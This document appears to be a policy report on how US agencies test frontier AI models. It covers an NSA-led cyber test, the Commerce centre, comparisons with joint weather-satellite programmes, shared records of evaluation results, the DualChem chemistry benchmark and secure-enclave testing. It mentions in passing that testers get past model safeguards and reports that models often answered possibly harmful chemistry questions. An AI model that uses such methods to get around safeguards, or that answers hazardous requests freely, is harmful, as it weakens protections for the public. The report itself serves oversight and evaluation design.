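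The test is also limited to cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The Commerce centre may still test it under its own agreements, but the order does not assign any agency to lead on that risk.

### A framework that only developers have seen

The White House reviewed a draft of the framework with developers on 4 August, three days after the deadline. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The administration planned to show the details only to companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research group, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

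There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, but less reason to hide the names of the responsible agencies or the way to contest a result. If those are secret, an agency outside the small group that wrote the framework could unknowingly duplicate an existing test.

The White House has told developers that the programme will leave out open-weight models, according to Defense One. Agencies need less help from the developer to test those models, but they would get no warning before release, and a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once others have copied it.

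Taking part may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. Forlini recounts that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they returned. After that, a developer may think it safer to offer early access. The Commerce Department has only an advisory role in the new test, but it normally administers export controls, which gives it one of the strongest powers over a release.

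### The dispute over the NSA's role

It makes sense to give the NSA a central role in cyber testing. The agency breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones, so its staff know what a useful attack looks like. They can compare a model's attack with methods that hostile governments already use, which civilian testers often can't see. They can also build tasks from secret software flaws that could not have appeared in the model's training data.

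Politicians from both parties support a role for the NSA, though not as the only tester. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thinks the Commerce Department should have a role as well, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). In his letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the NSA and the Commerce centre work together.

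The order only partly supports the Federation of American Scientists' objection that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. Three departments design the test together, so the NSA does not set the standard alone. If the director only decides which models pass, the Treasury and CISA have at least some say over how the test works.

On the literal reading, though, the director sets the threshold, which may matter more than the tasks. A well-designed test is little help if the threshold is so high that no model reaches it. The order doesn't name the agency that will run the test on each model, but the NSA is the most likely because it has classified computers and skilled hackers. The Treasury and CISA may also defer to it on technical questions. The federation is therefore right that the checks are weak, though it overstates how much of the design the NSA controls.

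The federation suggests giving the assessment to federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do research for the government under long-term contracts. Several already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government officials would still make the final decision.

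These centres would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. The federation sees their existing work with the agencies in charge of the test as an advantage, and it wants the Defense Department to appoint them. But a centre that hopes for more defence work might hesitate to tell the NSA that its test is faulty. The National Cyber Director could instead appoint the centre and receive its report directly. Assessment also takes time, and the 30-day period is already short. The centre could save time by reviewing the test and threshold in advance and then checking only a sample of models.

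The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One. He did not say whether this meant using models through the companies' own services, installing copies on government computers, or testing them before release. He also did not say whether any developer had yet handed over an unreleased model.

The agency has been trying out a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting that Defense One cites. Seeing what such models can do in practice should make its staff better testers. But an agency that benefits from a hacking ability may not want to publicise it or see the developer remove it. Although there is no public evidence that this incentive has affected a result,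 it is a reason to have someone else check the threshold.

Developers may worry about handing a model to part of the Defense Department. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company kept limits on some military uses, and Anthropic sued. The NSA still uses Anthropic's models despite the dispute, but a developer might prefer to give an unreleased model to a civilian centre that has no military use for it. To reassure developers, the order makes access subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.

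The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark, and with what resources. It also noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money in 2027 for another of its new tasks, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The service's list of tasks puts the lead agency first in each entry, with the NSA leading the classified test and the Treasury leading the developers' framework. But the order gives both jobs to the same three departments without naming a leader.

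Officials could remove much of this doubt with a short public document that reveals no test questions. It could name one agency that is accountable for the test, explain who sets the threshold, and give a way to dispute a result.

### The Commerce centre's independence

The centre was already weakening before the order. After its two directors' brief tenures, the head of NIST took over as acting director. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. In his letter of 26 June, Budd cited the article and referred to reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. He argued that the centre's published tests of Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

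Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an order of 29 September directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre became CAISSI, but the change of name gave it no new powers.

The centre's reporting line has changed more. White House officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously in the ABC News story. Critics worry that political staff could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which is plausible given how small its budget is.

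There is no public evidence yet that the White House has changed a finding. If the centre's budget grows and it starts publishing again, the hopeful view will look stronger. The critics will have a better case if the centre stays silent about American models while officials quote its results on Chinese ones. Either way, an informal arrangement is a problem because outsiders can't tell who gave an instruction or whether the centre was free to refuse it.

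This also matters to agencies that might rely on the centre's results. A hospital regulator, for example, might accept a test from NIST because it trusts NIST's scientists, but it would have less reason to do so if it thought the White House had edited the report. Requiring the centre to send its full results to every cleared agency at the same time would make it harder to edit them secretly, even if the public saw only a summary.

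### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration has since added a coordinator close to the president. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new* (2026). The Hindustan Times lists its three vice chairs as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. Security agencies are well represented, since Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

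The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its report to the president is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The topics include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The task force has also asked the president's scientific advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models. Their study could fill part of the gap left by an order that deals only with cyber capability, if someone is then assigned to test for the other risks.

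So far the force has concentrated on what companies report and how they check themselves. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and other problems. Clayton and the National Cyber Director will run a group on the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton has since said it is considering mandatory incident reporting (MeriTalk, 2026).

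The accord will produce its own test results. It commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them and outside auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting with the force on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They aim to have a committee of each board review compliance by 31 January. Both dates fall before the force's report is due. Unless the force arranges for testers to see the auditors' findings, agencies may pay to repeat work the companies have already done.

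The coordinating bodies already need some coordination among themselves. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up the task force in November to deal with criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI. The task force will work with Clayton and has a different purpose, but both bodies may ask the same companies about the same incidents.

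Democrats have two main objections to the force. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacks a durable strategy backed by congressional authority, and Representative Josh Gottheimer doubted that it would lead to real protections, as the Hindustan Times reports. Trahan's objection matters for testing because staff will hesitate to spend two years building a biological test for a body that could disappear with the next president. The February report could help by naming a lead agency for each risk and proposing laws to support those choices.

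### Laws that could put one agency in charge

The Paperwork Reduction Act already lets the director of OMB, the White House budget office, name a central collection agency to obtain information for two or more agencies (44 U.S.C. § 3509). The other agencies then may not collect that information themselves. OMB can also set out each agency's duties and how they share the cost. Under the same act, agencies need OMB's approval before they put the same questions to ten or more people or companies.

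OMB could choose the Commerce centre to ask AI developers about training, safeguards and past incidents on behalf of the NSA, CISA and Energy, so each developer would answer one questionnaire. The section gives the collecting agency no new power to force a company to reply.

The ten-person threshold could be an obstacle, because a questionnaire sent only to the developers with Commerce agreements and the signers of the accord would seem to fall below it. Together they number seven, if xAI and SpaceX count as one company.

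The threshold of ten may not stop OMB from using its section 3509 power, for two reasons. First, the threshold is part of the act's definition of a "collection of information", while section 3509 starts with the broader idea of obtaining "information" for several agencies. A lawyer could therefore argue that the power covers requests to fewer than ten companies. Second, OMB's rules presume that questions to all or most of an industry involve at least ten respondents. An agency could try to rebut this by showing that the industry has only seven members, but the total might well pass ten if smaller developers are included, as they were at the August meeting.

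The threshold probably doesn't rule out a central collection agency, but it makes the legal basis for collecting from a very small group of developers uncertain. The simplest solution is to send the questionnaire to at least ten developers. Congress could also remove the doubt by assigning the job to a named agency.

A bigger limitation is that testing a model differs from asking questions about it. OMB's rules generally exclude facts that officials obtain by direct observation, and watching a model try to break into a computer looks much like that. The act also exempts information that agencies collect during intelligence activities, which may cover some of the NSA's work. Section 3509 is therefore most useful for the paperwork around a test, and it would not clearly stop two agencies from running the same test.

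Congress could go further and make testing mandatory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Energy Department for developers of the most advanced systems. Those that released a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department has large computers, scientists with security clearances and relatively stable laboratories. It would still need the NSA's help with cyber tests, and developers would probably be warier of a tester that could fine them.

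Another option is to give the Commerce centre its own statute. Senators from both parties proposed this in the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024, but Congress did not pass it. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or rename. To protect the centre's independence, the law would also need to specify who can dismiss the director and when the centre must publish.

The Congressional Research Service also mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation of some models before companies deploy them, and a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set out frameworks for assessment and security testing. These proposals differ greatly in what they would require of companies. Any of them would also need money, which Congress usually provides through separate laws.

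### Japan and the European Union

Japan has both a cross-ministry institute and a central coordinator. A council of ministries and research bodies guides its AI Safety Institute, and a 2025 law created an AI headquarters under the prime minister. The institute can draw on several ministries without taking over their responsibilities, much as TRAINS draws on several agencies. It has no power to make a developer hand over a model. This suits a body that mostly writes guidance, but it would be a serious weakness if the institute had to examine a dangerous model that a company wanted to keep private.

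The European Union has gone much further towards a single lead. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The office can therefore deal with a developer once for all 27 member states. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate models. National authorities enforce most of the rules for other AI systems.

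The act also gives other authorities a way to get information from the lead agency. A national authority investigating a high-risk product, such as software that screens job applicants, can send the AI Office a reasoned request if it can't get the information it needs about the model inside. The office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. American agencies that ask the Commerce centre or the NSA for test results have no such public deadline.

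The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it isn't independent of politics either. It also lacks the classified knowledge that makes the NSA useful. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, whose intelligence services don't have to share what they know about hostile hackers with the office. Europe would still need those services to agree to help with the most secret cyber tests.

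## Two joint weather programmes, one that worked and one that failed

US arrangements for testing frontier AI are too new to judge by their results. Joint weather programmes have a much longer record. The Commerce Department and the military have worked together on several systems for collecting weather data, including a network of ground radars and a planned set of satellites. The radars are still in use more than 30 years after the first went into service. The White House ended the satellite programme in 2010, before it had launched any satellites.

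### One radar design for three agencies

The radar network is called NEXRAD, short for Next Generation Weather Radar. In 1980 the National Weather Service, the Air Force and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to develop one radar and install 175 of them. It is a Doppler radar, which sends out pulses and measures how their frequency changes when they bounce back. The change shows how fast rain or dust is moving towards or away from the radar, which helps forecasters spot tornadoes and dangerous winds. All three agencies wanted these measurements, the Weather Service to warn the public and the other two mainly to keep aircraft and bases safe.

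GAO's *Weather Forecasting* (1995) describes how the three partners divided the work. A joint programme office managed the radar purchase. The office was part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce agency that includes the Weather Service, but all three partners gave it staff and money. Each agency then owned, ran and repaired its own radars and shared the data.

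Because the radars had a common design, the agencies could also share support. A jointly staffed centre gave technical help with running and maintaining the radars, and a Weather Service depot in Kansas City handled spare parts and repairs for all the agencies.

By 1995 the agencies planned to install 163 radars for just over $1.4 billion. The Weather Service would pay $860 million for 119 of them, the Air Force $264 million for 30 and the FAA $293 million for 14. The FAA would pay more than the Air Force for fewer than half as many radars because it would also cover 20% of the cost of the Weather Service's radars, while the Air Force would cover 2.7%. The FAA had no radars of its own in the 48 contiguous states, so it depended heavily on the Weather Service there.

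The agreement required every radar to serve "the integrated needs of all three agencies". Thirteen Weather Service offices had permanent lines to Air Force radars, and each of those radars had three or four dial-up connections for other offices. This access was important because seven Air Force radars provided the only coverage of some areas.

The agreement also limited what one partner could ask of another. The Weather Service's river forecasters wanted Air Force radars to take in readings from rain gauges. The agreement expressly excluded this, so the forecasters did without and the Air Force did not have to change its radars.

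### Delays and broken radars

The programme nearly failed in 1990. The contractor, Unisys, was late and over budget, and its radars did not meet the specifications. A programme manager from that time thought the company had bid too low. NOAA suspended deliveries and considered ending the contract, but in August 1991 it reached a settlement that added $182 million to the price.

The Air Force could not afford the increase and dropped 13 radars. Eleven of them would have been overseas, so the other agencies lost little coverage and the programme continued. Later the FAA decided to put five radars in storage because it lacked the $18 million to install them. Two of these would have helped the Weather Service track hurricanes in the Caribbean, but the service had no formal requirement for radars there and was not sure it would pay for them itself.

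Keeping the radars running was also difficult. The agencies agreed that each radar should work 96% of the time, which allows about 15 days a year out of service. From January 1994 to early 1995, the monthly share of Air Force radars that met this target ranged from 38% to 90%, and the true share was probably lower. The Air Force's records showed that the radar at Eglin Air Force Base worked 100% of the time for four months, but staff at the base put the figure at 78% to 87%.

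GAO contacted technicians at seven Air Force sites and found that none had heard of the 96% target. The Weather Service's problem was that it checked only the average for all its radars. If nine radars work all the time and a tenth works 70% of the time, the average is 97%, but people near the tenth radar lack its coverage for about 110 days a year.

In testimony that October, also titled *Weather Forecasting* (1995), GAO judged the new radars far superior to the 40-year-old equipment they were replacing, although the new radars still missed the target. GAO reported that the programme had commissioned 125 radars by 2000, meaning they had passed the tests for official use.

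### The satellite merger

The satellite programme was the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System, or NPOESS. A polar satellite circles the Earth from north to south while the planet turns beneath it, so it covers the whole surface twice a day. Forecasts for three or more days ahead depend mainly on satellite data. Since the 1960s NOAA and the Air Force had each run their own polar satellites, which looked like duplication. In May 1994 President Clinton ordered them to merge the two programmes. The government expected the merger to save $1.3 billion, according to *The Cost Impacts of Jointness* (Dwyer, Szajnfarber and colleagues, 2014).

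NOAA managed the programme overall, the Air Force handled purchasing, and NASA brought in new technology. NOAA and the Defense Department shared most of the cost, while NASA paid for particular projects. The programme was originally estimated to cost $6.5 billion. GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2010) traces what happened after the main contract in 2002. The demonstration satellite in the table was a smaller project to test the new instruments.

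| Date of estimate | Total cost | Launch of demonstration satellite | Launch of first full satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | $7.0 billion | May 2006 | April 2009 |
| September 2004 | $8.1 billion | October 2006 | November 2009 |
| August 2005 | $8.1 billion | April 2008 | December 2010 |
| June 2006 | $12.5 billion | January 2010 | January 2013 |
| December 2008 | $13.95 billion | January 2010 | January 2013 |
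| June 2009 | $14.95 billion | January 2011 | March 2014 |

In August 2002 the first full satellite was 80 months from launch. Almost seven years later it was still 57 months away. The estimated cost per full satellite also roughly tripled, from about $1.2 billion in the 2002 plan, which had six, to about $3.7 billion in the 2009 plan, which had four. The later estimate covers more years of operation, so the comparison is rough.

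In November 2005 the overrun passed 25%, and by law the Defense Department had to justify the programme or end it. The restructuring of June 2006 cut the satellites from six to four, the instruments from 13 to nine and the data products from 55 to 39. Officials protected existing weather forecasts and cut mostly climate, ocean and space measurements. Climate scientists objected, and in 2008 the agencies put two of the sensors back.

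The delays were dangerous because the new satellites were supposed to replace both old systems. The NPOESS Independent Review Team, a group of senior space and weather experts, reported in June 2009 that the remaining launches of old and new satellites carried a 41% chance of a failure. A failure would probably leave a years-long gap in the data. The demonstration satellite, designed to test instruments, would have to supply data for everyday forecasts.

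### A committee without the power to decide

An executive committee oversaw NPOESS. Its members were the heads of NOAA and NASA and the Defense Department under secretary in charge of buying equipment. Under a 1995 agreement, all three had to agree on a major purchasing decision before the under secretary could make it final.

But GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2009) found that no Defense under secretary ever came to a committee meeting. The Under Secretary of the Air Force attended instead and had no authority to approve the programme's cost or schedule. The committee once agreed on the details of both, but the Defense under secretary's office overruled it, and months of renegotiation followed. Later the Commerce Secretary and the head of NASA signed a new agreement between the agencies, but the Defense under secretary refused to approve it. They spent another year arguing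 over whether he had to "consult" the committee or "coordinate" with it.

The committee also failed to follow up on its own instructions. GAO counted 18 between March 2007 and December 2008 but could confirm only seven as completed, though the programme later put the number at 12. A dispute about the satellites' security requirements went on for two years before anyone told the committee.

Defense officials denied that the under secretary's absence was the main problem. They accused two senior NOAA officials of limiting what the programme's executive could tell the committee. NOAA and the executive strongly disagreed, and NASA thought NOAA's oversight was a healthy check.

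Better attendance would have helped, but the agencies also wanted different satellites. The review team found that Defense would accept the old satellites' performance and would not pay for anything better. NOAA's forecasters were already using data from NASA's more advanced research satellites, so the old standard would have been a step back for them. NASA needed similar data for climate research. Each agency had a reasonable position, but no committee member could make another pay for something it did not want. The team concluded that only the White House could settle the disagreement.

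The budget made compromise harder. The team thought NPOESS had less than an even chance of staying within its budget and would need over $1 billion more for an 80% chance. Managers made choices that saved money in the short term but raised later costs. For example, they halted work on a second ozone sensor to pay for repairs to a camera, which delayed the sensor by about a year.

The team advised the government to put one agency in charge of the staff, budget and contracts. It preferred NOAA, with NASA buying the satellites on NOAA's behalf. NOAA's head, Jane Lubchenco, told senators that management by three agencies was a major cause of the trouble, according to Satellite Today's *NPOESS Roasted At Senate Hearing; Multi-Agencies Forum Causes Failure* (2009).

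In February 2010 the White House split the programme. NOAA took the satellites that cross the equator in the afternoon, and Defense took the early-morning ones. The two agencies together would probably spend more than the official $13.95 billion estimate for NPOESS, since NOAA expected to spend $11.9 billion through 2024 and Defense almost $5 billion by 2015 alone. GAO also warned that each agency might ignore the other's needs. NOAA, for instance, planned to leave out a microwave sensor and get the data from a foreign satellite, which might not suit the Army and Navy.

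### Comparing the two programmes

| | NEXRAD | NPOESS |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | One radar, with some limits on what partners could ask | Civilian, military and climate needs on the same satellites |
| Decision rights | A joint office inside NOAA for the purchase; each agency ran its own radars | Committee agreement, then approval by a Defense official who did not attend |
| Money | Each agency bought its own radars; two also paid a fixed share of the Weather Service's | NOAA and Defense funded the same satellites and disagreed about how good they should be |
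| Technical novelty | One new design, with over 100 copies that technicians could repair | Up to 13 instruments, in few copies, with no repairs in orbit |
| Exit | An agency could drop some radars and the rest still worked | Leaving meant dividing contracts, staff and half-built satellites |

Decision rights were probably the most important difference that officials could control. When Unisys got into trouble, NOAA could stop deliveries and negotiate a settlement. In NPOESS, NOAA was responsible for the programme as a whole, but a Defense official had the final say on the purchase and could reject a compromise without hearing the argument for it.

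Funding arrangements and agencies' ability to withdraw also affected how each programme handled disagreement. When NEXRAD radar prices rose, the Air Force could buy fewer radars, but an agency that wanted a cheaper NPOESS satellite had to persuade its partners to accept a worse one. NEXRAD's looser arrangement left gaps, as the FAA's stored radars show, but a shortage of money at one agency did not stop the others.

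### Were the satellites simply harder to build?

NPOESS might have failed under any management. Of the 22 serious risks that reached its committee in 2008, 18 concerned two difficult sensors, the camera and an instrument for measuring temperature and moisture. In 2009 a subcontractor ignored proper test procedures and damaged parts for the temperature and moisture instrument. A better committee could hardly have prevented this error, which delayed the instrument by 11 months.

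To find out how much management contributed, Dwyer, Szajnfarber and colleagues interviewed 57 people from the programme and divided its history into six periods. For each period they scored the technology's complexity, based on how immature the parts were, how far requirements conflicted, and how the parts affected one another. They scored the organisation separately, giving it a higher score when the people responsible for a task lacked the authority to make decisions about it.

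Dwyer and colleagues found that most of the technical complexity came from early decisions. Interviewees described the first list of requirements as the agencies' separate demands joined together. The list added four instruments, including a radar altimeter mainly for the Navy. The technology became more complex through the 1990s, but the official cost estimate stayed low until after the main contract in 2002. The researchers argue that the divided organisation first allowed the agencies to underestimate the cost and later added to it by slowing decisions.

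If they are right, the instruments were hard to build partly because of how the agencies managed the programme. An agency working alone would have had less reason to put every partner's sensor on one satellite. But the scores depend on the researchers' judgement, and people who worked on a failed programme may prefer to blame its organisation rather than their own engineering.

NOAA's successor to NPOESS, the Joint Polar Satellite System, kept at least five of the same instruments, but NOAA now had the final say and NASA acted as its buyer, as GAO reported. The expected cost still rose to $12.9 billion. The first launch also slipped after NOAA received only a third of the programme's expected funding in 2011, according to Spaceflight Now. Having a clear lead agency therefore did not make the satellites cheap or protect their budget. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the new programme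 inherited its instruments and contracts from NPOESS.

Other joint programmes have had similar trouble. *Joint Space Programs Rarely Save Money, Report Finds* describes a National Research Council study of American and international partnerships. Agencies may be more likely to seek partners for their hardest projects, which would make joint work look worse than it is. But Dwyer (2014), in *The Cost of Jointness*, compared NPOESS with the two programmes that replaced it and concluded that a joint programme's costs grow when agencies try to keep or regain their independence, which suggests that partnership itself adds cost.

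The sensors probably caused many of the delays, while the management probably explains why the agencies demanded so much and took so long to respond. NEXRAD's success can't settle the question, because its radars were easier to repair and its partners' needs were more alike. GAO's 1995 review did not assess whether joint management had made the radars better.

### What a joint AI test facility could copy

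Suppose the Commerce centre, the NSA and the Energy Department set up a joint facility to test frontier models. They could share the secure computers, the harness and the arrangements for model access, much as the radar agencies shared a design and a repair depot. Each agency would write its own tasks and be responsible for its own results. If Energy ran short of money and left, the other two could continue the cyber tests.

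One named official should be able to settle everyday questions, such as which version of a model to test or how many tokens to allow. For larger questions, each agency should send someone who can commit it to a decision. If they still disagree after a few days, the dispute should go to the White House. AI testers need a quick answer even more than satellite builders do, because a developer may give them a model for no more than 30 days. A civilian agency and a spy agency that share computers are also likely to argue over security rules, and they can't spend two years settling it.

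An agency that wants to add something to a joint programme should normally pay for it. NPOESS grew partly because the partners could add requirements without paying the full cost. The rule needs exceptions, since a small health agency might know about a serious biological risk but have no money to test for it. The partners could then agree to share the cost before work starts.

The radars' breakdowns also suggest setting a standard for the service and informing the staff responsible for meeting it. If the electricity regulator relies on the NSA to test models within ten days, the facility should report how often the NSA meets that deadline for the regulator. An average across all users could hide long delays for one of them.

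Other lessons from the satellites matter less because most AI tests are far cheaper. The $1 billion shortfall in the NPOESS budget would fund the Commerce centre at its current level for 100 years. Agencies can afford to keep their own tests while they try a joint facility, and to leave if it does not help.

AI tests also go out of date much faster. A radar design from the 1980s is still useful because storms do not change in response to it. Developers release new AI models every few months, and officials learn little from a test once every model passes it. The agencies can share computers and access arrangements for years, but they will have to replace the test tasks often. If three agencies would take longer to agree on new tasks than one would take to write them, one agency should write them and offer them to the others.

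## Building a shared store of test sets and results

Agencies that share test tasks need a place to find the tasks, the software that runs them and the results so far. This could be a single database or several databases with a common catalogue. Its managers have to decide who may see what and prevent a mistake in one test set from misleading every agency that borrows it.

### What to share and how

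Access can take four forms. With open access, anyone can download the material. With registered access, users identify themselves, accept conditions and leave a contact address. In a secure room, which may be a physical room or a locked-down computer system, users can read the material but can't take copies. Finally, an agency can run a test on request and give users the result without showing them the questions.

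| Material | Who needs it | Danger of disclosure | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as how to choose tasks and write prompts | Testers, developers, researchers | Low, except for tricks that get past safeguards | Open |
| Software, including harnesses and scoring code | Testers | Scoring code can reveal answers or loopholes | Open, except scoring code for secret tests |
| Scores | Officials, regulators, government buyers | A high score on a dangerous task tells attackers which model to use | Open for public models, registered for unreleased ones |
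| Full transcripts | Testers who want to check a result; the developer | They contain working attacks and copies of the questions | Secure room |
| Held-out test items | Very few people besides the owner | Developers could train on them, and some contain hazardous knowledge | Run on request |
| Classified findings | Officials with clearance who have to act on them | Adversaries could learn which attacks the government can detect | Classified secure room, with a short public version |

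The order is only a rough guide. A transcript of a model tidying a spreadsheet is harmless, while a single score for an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. Developers need to know how testers got past a safeguard so that they can repair it, but they could train on the held-out questions if they received them. A tester could give the developer complete transcripts for ten tasks and then retire those tasks.

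Agencies can describe even a dangerous test set without releasing it. ISED suggests they explain how they built and checked the set, and perhaps add some made-up examples. Another agency can then judge whether the test suits its purpose before asking for it to be run.

Through NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), researchers and other experts can give NIST a dataset and a task, and NIST tests leading models on it and sends back a comparison, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST's *AITE FAQ* promotes this as a way to get careful measurements without having to run the evaluation. AITE would suit a benefits office that has thousands of old claims but no AI testers.

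The benefits office would have to wait, though, because AITE is starting with image analysis and NIST plans to add language tasks later. The office would also need legal authority to hand over claimants' details, and legal barriers have stopped such sharing in other fields. NIST cautions that early results from a few datasets don't predict how a model will perform in general.

### The record behind a score

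Public results often lack the details that another agency would need to interpret a score. Researchers at IBM, Hugging Face and elsewhere have collected about 230,000 results in a public database called EveryEvalEver. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, model providers named the platform that ran the model only 2% of the time. They gave important settings, such as the one that controls how random the model's answers are, less than 25% of the time.

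Each record in the database has four blocks of information: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, what settings they used, and how to interpret the score. Contributors can leave fields blank, but readers can see which ones are missing. Nobody can delete a record or quietly overwrite it. If two results conflict, both stay in the database.

Government testers could copy these rules, but their records need extra fields for whether the safeguards were on, what faults the test has and what an agency may do with the result. Here is an invented record for Agency A's run in the earlier inventory.

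| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Number A-0417, first edition, April |
| Model version | Model X, March release, through a private connection to the developer |
| Safeguards | Filters off; refusals from the model's own training still active |
| Test set | Intrusion Set 1, version 1.2, with 250 tasks |
| Harness | Inspect with a simple agent; code and prompts attached |
| Limits | One million tokens and four hours for each task; no internet access |
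| Attempts | One for each task |
| Scorer | Software that looks for a hidden code on the target computer; a person also read 50 transcripts |
| Result | 96 of 240 scored tasks, or 40% |
| Uncertainty | 34% to 46% (95% confidence interval) |
| Known faults | Ten tasks rejected correct solutions, so Agency A left them out of the score |
| Permitted uses | Security decisions by cleared staff at TRAINS agencies; not for choosing products |
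| Contact | Agency A's testing team |

With this record, Agency B could have seen that its planned run would be identical to Agency A's, and Agency C could have seen that Agency A's result would not answer its question.

A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent try, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of solving it at least once in five tries. A reader who doesn't know how many attempts the testers allowed could badly misjudge the model.

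The uncertainty comes from a standard formula. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the 95% interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 40% on 240 tasks has an interval of 6 percentage points either way. The interval shows how far the score might move if the testers had drawn a different set of similar tasks. It doesn't account for a weak prompt, a broken harness or wrong answers in the scoring key, so the record also needs a field for known faults. Testers should write "none known" in that field if they have looked and "not checked" if they haven't, because a blank could mean either.

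IBM Research estimates that reproducing the database's aggregated results would cost up to $370,000. The estimate excludes tests of agents, tests of models that reason at length, and repeated runs, all of which take far more computing. Government tests of hacking ability are mostly tests of agents, so a good record of past results could save an agency a lot of money.

### DualChem, a test that agencies could share

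DualChem, the chemistry test that took so much expert labour, came out of a collaborative research and development agreement (CRADA) that Scale AI and the Commerce centre announced in February 2025. A CRADA lets a federal body and a company do research together. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop, and Scale contributed its experience of building tests. Scale published the results 20 months later, in October 2026.

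Earlier chemistry tests mostly consisted of openly harmful requests. DualChem's 600 questions, on topics such as molecule design and synthesis procedures, are more ambiguous. Scale wanted to learn how models handle such questions and how much the models could help a novice.

Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models. They were generally right about 50% of the time, and the best about 67%. The models' ratings of how serious a question was varied significantly compared with experts' ratings. Models usually answered a question even when they identified that it might have a harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

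Officials can learn something about safeguards from these results, but less about how much a model helps a novice. A novice using a model that scores 67% on DualChem could still be unable to do the laboratory work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) leaves the question of how much a model helps to a different kind of study, which compares people who use a model with people who use, for example, an internet search.

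Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the data are held out and that no model had seen the questions before. FedScoop did not report whether Scale, the Commerce centre or both hold the questions. If only Scale has them, an agency that wants to borrow the test depends on a company that also works for private clients. The centre could run the test for other agencies without asking Scale each time if it has its own copy.

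It would also help to know how Scale accessed the closed models. If it used the developers' ordinary online services, the questions have already passed through their computers. Later agreements of this kind should name who holds the questions, list the agencies that may run them, require a log of every run, and specify who keeps the questions if the company's ownership changes.

### Testing a closed model without revealing the questions

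An agency that runs a test on request can hide the questions from other agencies, but hiding them from the developer of a closed model is harder. Testers normally send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but they depend on trust and can't rule out accidents.

In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software that lets organisations run joint computations without showing each other their data. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), they will research ways to run evaluations while keeping the model, the test or the data confidential, and they plan to use OpenMined's program PySyft. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards, for example on measuring how AI affects productivity.

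Other organisations have already tried PySyft on real assets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the method, which relies on a secure enclave. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. A test has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The tester prepares the questions and the scoring code.
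2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. The only extra power this gives is the ability to switch it off.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software. The fingerprint is a code computed from the software, and it changes if anyone alters the program. The chip signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer, and each side compares it with the fingerprint of the software it agreed to use.
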